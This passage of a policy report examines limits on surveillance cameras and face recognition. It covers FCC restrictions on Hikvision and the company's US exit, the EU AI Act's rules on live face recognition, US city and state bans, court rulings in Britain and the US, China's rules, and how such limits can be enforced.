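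Stopping sales also leaves installed cameras in place, and FCC rules may make those easier to hack. The October 2025 order barred certain changes to equipment the FCC had already authorised, including software updates in some cases. The FCC waived this for foreign drones and routers so that owners could still get security fixes, and in July 2026 it proposed allowing basic updates for covered equipment more generally. Until such updates are allowed, a rule meant to keep out Chinese intelligence could leave old Hikvision cameras without security fixes and easier for any intelligence service to hack.

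### Enforcement, and Hikvision's retreat

The FCC has enforced these rules mostly through sellers. In October 2025 large American retailers took down millions of listings for prohibited Chinese electronics, according to The Standard's *Major US online retailers remove listings for millions of prohibited Chinese electronics*. The July 2026 order makes online marketplaces responsible for unauthorised equipment that other companies sell on them. In April 2026 the FCC sent Hikvision a notice of violation for declaring devices compliant when their test reports showed they were not.

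States are also restricting sales. Under a settlement with Nebraska's attorney general, two related companies, Resideo and ADI, will stop selling Hikvision and Dahua products in the state (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI*). The settlement covers home cameras, which the federal ban on older models does not.

Hikvision has been challenging the October 2025 order in the D.C. Circuit since December 2025. It argues that Congress never gave the FCC the power to pull equipment it has already authorised (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). Motorola Solutions, which sells rival cameras, has joined the case on the government's side. At oral argument this autumn, the judges did not seem persuaded by Hikvision (Law360, *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*). The court does not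 appear to have ruled as of early December.

In April, Hikvision told its dealers that it strongly opposed the ban and would continue to support them. In November it confirmed that it would stop supplying video surveillance cameras to the US, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). The magazine adds that the company is not necessarily leaving the American security market altogether. Hikvision also makes products such as door-entry systems and alarms.

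Under the rules, Hikvision could have kept selling older cameras to homes and restaurants. But its newest authorised models were four years old, and each sale carried the risk that the camera would end up on a police station. A partial ban can achieve as much as a full one if it makes the remaining sales too difficult for a company to continue.

### People watched in other countries

The FCC's restrictions do not protect a protester in Kampala from the Ugandan police. The agency has authority only over the American market, and its concern is footage reaching Beijing. Other governments have acted for similar reasons. In 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business, and the minister responsible cited national security, according to TRT World.

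The bans might even make things worse by pushing camera makers towards poorer countries with weaker courts. A company that loses American customers can move its sales staff to Latin America or Africa and offer unsold stock there at a discount. Hikvision (2026) reported "sustained, robust growth" in emerging markets during 2025, and RMB 27.2 billion in overseas revenue from its main business.

Falling sales in China seem to be pushing Hikvision abroad more than the loss of the American market, though. Its foreign sales grew by roughly 5% in 2025 while its total revenue stayed almost flat, so sales at home must have shrunk. That would have given it good reason to look for customers abroad even with the American market open. Kampala could also already buy as many cameras as it could pay for, so a camera that doesn't go to Texas gives Uganda no new capability. The exit announced in November is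 too recent to show up in any sales figures, so it may still have a modest effect.

### Europe's ban on live face recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from comparing everyone at a crossing like the woman's with a watchlist as they pass. Police may still do this to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

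Police can use these exceptions only where their country has passed a law that allows them. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the application fails, they have to stop and delete the results.

The limits are much looser for recorded video. Police who search last week's footage for a particular suspect will need approval within 48 hours. They will not need it to make an initial identification of an unknown suspect if the search is based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Initial identification is the most common reason to run a face search. These requirements are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Council and the Parliament backed December 2027 as the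 new date.

The Act also does not apply to systems used solely for national security, and it does not stop European companies from exporting systems that police in Europe could not legally use.

Hungary tested the AI Act's ban on live face recognition within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Pride marches and extended police use of face recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned march. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about €500. Lawyers argued that this broke the AI Act, which allows police to use live face recognition on suspects only for offences punishable by at least four years in prison. The government could answer that police would identify people from recordings afterwards, which the ban does not cover. In June well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest. The police announced that they would not fine the marchers, apparently more because of the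 crowd's size than because of the ban, but prosecutors later charged the city's mayor, who had hosted the event.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. These fines are aimed at companies, and each member state decides to what extent its own police can be fined.

Europe's older data protection law has a longer record, and regulators have used it to stop systems that were already built and paid for. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority refused to approve a live facial recognition system for the interior ministry's police because it had no legal basis. The same year Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning every shopper's face to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. Regulators have had less success with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of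 images of faces from the internet. Several European authorities fined it tens of millions of euros, but it has no office in Europe and has mostly not paid.

### American cities and states

San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition in 2019. More than a dozen cities followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned businesses from using it in places open to the public.

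These bans bind only a city's own officers, and some officers got around them by asking other forces to run face searches. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco's police had done this at least five times and Austin's at least 13 times.

A New Orleans ordinance allowed face searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Post* revealed that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had for about two years been scanning the streets with more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to police officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief paused them shortly before the story appeared. The ordinance was not written with the possibility in mind that someone outside the police might run the system and send them the results.

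Some limits did not last. Virginia's legislature effectively banned face recognition by local police in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 as violent crime rose.

The toughest American enforcement has been against companies. Illinois lets people sue a business that takes their biometric data without consent, but the law exempts government agencies. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under that law. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after its stores had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

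### What judges have required

Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned his face in a shopping street and at a protest. In 2020 England's Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful. It found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force rewrote its policies and went back to using the system. Six years after the ruling, London's police won their own case partly because they had written rules of this kind, so the Bridges ruling may have secured the future of live face recognition in Britain as well as improving it.

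American judges have mostly dealt with mistaken arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face search wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, officers there may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software that had identified him. Such rulings matter because people can't challenge a search they never learn about.

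### China's limits, and who is exempt

China also restricts face recognition, sometimes more strictly than American states do. Rules in force since June 2025 require companies to have a specific purpose and generally to get each person's separate consent. If another way to prove identity would work, companies must offer it. They may not put the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 or more people has to register with the authorities.

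Chinese courts have enforced limits on face recognition against businesses. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that wanted to scan the faces of annual ticket holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who refuse to use face recognition to enter their housing compounds.

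China's 2025 rules do almost nothing for pedestrians filmed by the police, who can still record public places for security without consent. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of the two bodies that issued the rules. China's 2026 camera labels let shoppers compare products such as baby monitors, but they exempt public security cameras, which people don't get to choose.

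This combination makes sense for the Chinese government because leaks and fraud by private companies make people angry, and curbing them does not limit the police. The number of privacy rules in a country is therefore a poor guide to how freely its people can attend a protest.

### Do limits on use need courts?

A common argument is that limits on use work only where courts can bind the police. Russia's experience supports this, since the European Court of Human Rights ruling in Nikolay Glukhin's favour changed nothing there. In China, a visitor won a lawsuit against a wildlife park over facial recognition, but there is no known comparable ruling against a police camera network.

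In Italy and Serbia, data protection authorities held up live face recognition without waiting for a judge to forbid it. Serbia's courts are not known for standing up to the government, but its ministers also cared about criticism from abroad. Limits on use may therefore work even where courts are weak, if the government has another reason to obey the law.

Independent courts are not enough to enforce limits on use either. San Francisco and New Orleans have such courts, yet officers there got around the rules on face searches for years. Journalists uncovered this, as they did when local police shared number-plate data with immigration officers. Courts act only when somebody brings a case, and a face search gives the person searched no sign that it happened. Limits therefore depend on outsiders being able to see the searches, through server logs that officers cannot edit and a duty to tell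 defendants.

Limits on storage are simpler to follow and enforce. New Hampshire requires its police to delete number-plate records within three minutes unless the plate matches a list of wanted vehicles or the record is needed in a case, whereas Flock's usual limit is 30 days. An auditor can check compliance with a three-minute rule by looking at the stored records, without judging anyone's reasons for a search. New Hampshire's police still get an alert when a stolen car passes a camera, but they don't have a month of records of everyone's journeys to share with police in other states.
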